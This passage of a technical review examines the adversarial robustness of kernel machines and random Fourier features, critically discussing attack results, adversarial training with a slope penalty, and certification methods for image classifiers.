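For the Gaussian kernel, switching from the hinge to the logistic loss lowered clean accuracy by 2.7 points and raised accuracy under the gradient attack by almost 22. Part of kernel logistic regression's lead therefore comes from trading accuracy for flatness. This trade-off can't explain all the results, because the Laplacian support vector machine has the highest clean accuracy in the table and still reaches 69.1% under attack.

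The results on other data were less clear. On CIFAR-10, kernel machines beat fully connected networks on four of five randomly chosen class pairs, by up to 4 points. The convolutional network did about as well as the kernel machines against Euclidean attacks and better against maximum-norm attacks.

On the non-image data, the attack had to produce records that obey rules mined from the dataset. With the smallest attack budget on the phishing data, the recursive feature machine scored highest with 63.5%, compared with 42.0% for the network and 31.1% for the ordinary kernel machine. On the bank data, the ordinary kernel machine did better than the recursive feature machine. The claim that kernel machines are more robust on these two datasets therefore holds only for the better kernel model on each.

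The network clearly outperformed the kernel machine on the Adult census data, where the kernel machine's clean accuracy was just 72.4%. Rahimi and Recht's random features had reached about 85% on Adult in 2007, so this kernel machine was probably badly fitted, and the result is weak evidence about kernels in general.

### Random features under attack

Yadav and colleagues used 5,000 and 20,000 random features for the class pairs, and between 10,000 and 60,000 for ten classes. With either loss, Gaussian models became steadily more robust as the number of features grew. With enough features, they were in many cases more robust than both kinds of ordinarily trained network. This agrees with the earlier calculation that more frequencies reduce the extra slope from sampling error.

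Even with 50,000 features, the sampled Gaussian model was less robust than the exact machine. On Fashion-MNIST at 8/255, its accuracy was 42.9%, compared with 72.3% for the exact machine with the same type of loss. The two may have had different bandwidths, so sampling error may not explain the whole gap.

Accuracy under attack is also an upper bound on certified accuracy, so no sound certificate for this sampled model can certify more than 63.7% of the same test images at 4/255 or 42.9% at 8/255. The same limits apply at Euclidean radii of 0.44 and 0.88, because those balls contain the corresponding maximum-norm balls. A higher figure would mean a bug in the certifier or the evaluation.

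For Laplacian features, the gradient attacks were badly misleading. The table shows the percentage accuracy on KMNIST of two models trained with the logistic loss.

| Perturbation | Exact kernel, gradient attack | Exact kernel, gradient-free | 50,000 random features, gradient attack | 50,000 random features, gradient-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 89.4 | 89.4 |
| 1/255 | 91.6 | 91.8 | 87.2 | 77.1 |
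| 8/255 | 85.1 | 88.0 | 84.6 | 30.1 |
| 20/255 | 62.6 | 76.6 | 81.1 | 8.6 |

With gradient attacks alone, the sampled model would have looked more robust than the exact machine at 20/255. The gradient-free attack reduced its accuracy to 8.6%, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

Yadav and colleagues attribute this to the heavy tails of the frequency distribution, and a rough calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Their Laplacian kernel uses the Euclidean distance, $\exp(-\|x-y\|/\sigma)$. With $\sigma=1$, 784 pixels and 50,000 frequencies, the highest frequency is typically about 1.6 million. If all waves have equal weight and random directions, the fastest wave's contribution to the gradient is about 50 times as large as the combined contribution of the 98% of waves with frequencies below 1,000. A few of the fastest waves therefore dominate the gradient, and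 the contribution of the very fastest changes sign again after a step of two millionths.

The gradient-free attack avoids this by comparing points a small distance $\alpha$ apart on either side of the input. For a single wave with phase $t$ and a test direction $\Delta$, the estimated slope is

$$\frac{\cos(t+\alpha w\cdot\Delta)-\cos(t-\alpha w\cdot\Delta)}{2\alpha}=-\sin t\;\frac{\sin(\alpha\,w\cdot\Delta)}{\alpha}.$$

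Its size is at most $1/\alpha$, however fast the wave, so the slow waves, which carry most of the information about the class, determine the attack's direction. A gradient attack on the Gaussian average of the score would probably work for the same reason, and for random Fourier features that average has an exact formula.

The exact kernel machine has no such high-frequency waves. Less smooth Matérn kernels were more robust to attacks than smoother ones on three of the four image datasets. This seems to conflict with the earlier slope certificates, which give better guarantees for smooth kernels and none for the Laplacian.

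A likely reason is that test images lie far from all training images, where the sharp peak of the Laplacian kernel has no effect. At distance $d$ from a training point, the relative rate of change is $d/\sigma^2$ for a Gaussian kernel value and $1/\sigma$ for a Laplacian one, so the Laplacian value is more stable when $d$ exceeds the bandwidth $\sigma$. Consistent with this, the closed-form certificate for the Euclidean version of the Laplacian kernel guarantees a Euclidean radius of $\tfrac{\sigma}{2}\ln(P/N)$, where $P$ and $N$ are the positive and negative parts of the score.

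### Adversarial training with a slope penalty

Yadav and colleagues also trained kernel machines to resist perturbations of the input itself, unlike the earlier methods that place the adversary in feature space. Their objective for two classes and the maximum norm adds a slope penalty to the logistic loss:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\ln\big(1+e^{-y_if(x_i)}\big)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_1\Big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|f\|^2.$$

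The optimization problem is convex in $f$. The best solution contains derivatives of the kernel at the training points in addition to the usual sum of kernel values. The algorithm alternates between updating the coefficients and updating a bounded perturbation for each training image.

For 60,000 images of 784 pixels in ten classes, the general solution has about 471 million coefficients. Yadav and colleagues restrict its form, which reduces the number to about 48 million but makes the problem non-convex. Training then took about 24 hours, compared with roughly 15 minutes for an adversarially trained network, 30 seconds for ordinary kernel logistic regression and one second for random features.

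They derive the objective from a linear approximation of $f$ around each training point, so it can fall below the true worst-case loss when the score is strongly curved, even though they describe it as an upper bound. Adding the curvature term from the gradient-and-curvature certificate would make it a true upper bound and keep it convex for random features.

On KMNIST, the Gaussian machine trained with the penalty had 88.4% clean accuracy and 82.4% accuracy under the gradient attack at 20/255. The same attack reduced an ordinary Gaussian support vector machine's accuracy from 93.1% to 49.5%.

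### Why none of this is a certificate

All the robustness figures from Yadav and colleagues are upper bounds. They estimated the distance from individual images to the decision boundary by repeating AutoPGD with different budgets, then compared models by the ratio of these distances. For the median KMNIST image, the estimated distance for kernel logistic regression was nearly twice that for the adversarially trained networks. But a ratio of two upper bounds doesn't bound the true ratio in either direction. If an attack finds changes of 0.10 for one model and 0.05 for another, the true distances could be 0.04 and 0.05, which would make the first model less robust.

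Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the main attacks were developed for networks and could overestimate the robustness of kernel machines. They think this unlikely because kernel scores are smooth. They also list as limitations the simple datasets, the use of only norm-bounded changes for images, the lack of theoretical guarantees and the unexplained behaviour of Laplacian features.

The study also reports two different figures for the Gaussian support vector machine at 40/255 on KMNIST, 16.2% in the text and 3.9% in the appendix. Gaussian kernel ridge regression has 12.5% there, so which of the two models ranks higher depends on which figure is used. Small differences between models in this study therefore deserve little trust.

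They regard certification of kernel machines as difficult because the decision boundaries are not convex. This is true of exact certification, but a valid lower bound takes much less work. The method that bounds each Gaussian kernel value by a line in the squared distance would apply directly to their trained machines. Logistic loss usually leaves every coefficient non-zero, so computing each radius would require the distances to all training images, but this is still a modest computation for 60,000 small images. Applying the method would show how much of the observed lead can be proved.

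### Earlier studies that found kernel machines fragile

Support vector machines were among the first classifiers known to be vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Brau and colleagues credit Biggio and colleagues with showing that small changes to an input at test time can make both support vector machines and neural networks misclassify it.

Yadav and colleagues also discuss two studies of kernel machines that reached less favourable conclusions than their own. Wang's master's thesis *Adversarial Examples in Simpler Settings* (2021) found that support vector machines with linear and Gaussian kernels were not robust. Han and Rubinstein (2017) attacked Gaussian support vector machines with gradient descent and found that carefully reducing the kernel's smoothness made them much harder to fool.

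Yadav and colleagues reply that properly tuned kernel machines are robust, but their tables support a weaker claim. The Gaussian support vector machine on Fashion-MNIST, chosen for its clean accuracy, kept 50.7% accuracy at a perturbation of 8/255 but only 8.3% at 20/255 and 0.2% at 32/255. It is fragile in absolute terms, even if an ordinarily trained network does worse. The choice of kernel, loss and bandwidth also changes the result by tens of percentage points, so different experiments can justify opposite conclusions about whether kernel machines are robust.

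### Which advantages come from the cosines

Several of these advantages do not depend on cosines. In any network with one hidden layer, the input range of each hidden neuron can be computed exactly, and a single weight matrix determines the slope bounds. The gradient-and-curvature certificate also applies if the activation function has a bounded second derivative, as the sigmoid does. Training is convex for random Fourier features because the hidden layer is fixed, so it is also convex for random ReLU features.

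Other properties do depend on the cosines. The paired feature map has the same local stretch at every input, the score's average under Gaussian noise can be computed exactly, and no cosine, however high its frequency, can change the score by more than twice the size of its weight. But periodic functions are unusually hard for verifiers to bound with straight lines.

The exact kernel machine has the advantage that distant training points have little influence and the bound can use distances directly. A sampled model loses this locality because every cosine extends over the whole input space. The main limitation of kernels is on complicated images, where Euclidean distance between pixel values measures similarity poorly and deep networks learn a better measure.

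The attack study cannot separate these causes because its networks and kernel machines differ in depth, activation, training and loss. A more informative experiment would train classifiers on equal numbers of random cosine, sigmoid and ReLU features with the same loss, then certify and attack each classifier.

The table puts the methods side by side. Its accuracy figures come from different datasets and radii, so they do not rank the methods.

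| Method | Guarantee | Main assumption | Cost per input | Scale | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz-constrained network (Hu and colleagues) | Deterministic, Euclidean | Every layer keeps its Lipschitz bound | One evaluation | ImageNet, up to 2 billion parameters | Certified accuracy up to 8% above earlier Lipschitz networks at radius 1 |
| Network verified by branch and bound (Shi and colleagues) | Deterministic, maximum norm | Sound bounds for every activation | Up to 300 seconds in the CIFAR-10 tests | Small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 | 62 to 92 of 100 MNIST images at 0.012 to 0.015 |
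| Randomized smoothing (Cohen and colleagues) | Probabilistic, Euclidean | The smoothed model is the one in use | 100,000 evaluations | ImageNet | 49% certified at 0.5, 67% clean |
| Gaussian support vector machine with SAVer (Ranzato and Zanella) | Deterministic, maximum norm | Exact kernel | Under 0.5 seconds | MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | All correctly classified images among 100 at 0.03 |
| Random Fourier features, slope or curvature bound | Deterministic, Euclidean | Frequencies fixed after sampling | One evaluation, plus a gradient for curvature | Computable for thousands of waves and image-sized inputs | Estimated radii of 0.36 and 1.0 in the image-sized example |
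| Gaussian random features under attack (Yadav and colleagues) | None | The attack finds the weak points | 5 to 10 minutes for a whole test | Up to 60,000 features | At most 42.9% at 8/255 on Fashion-MNIST, 89.7% clean |
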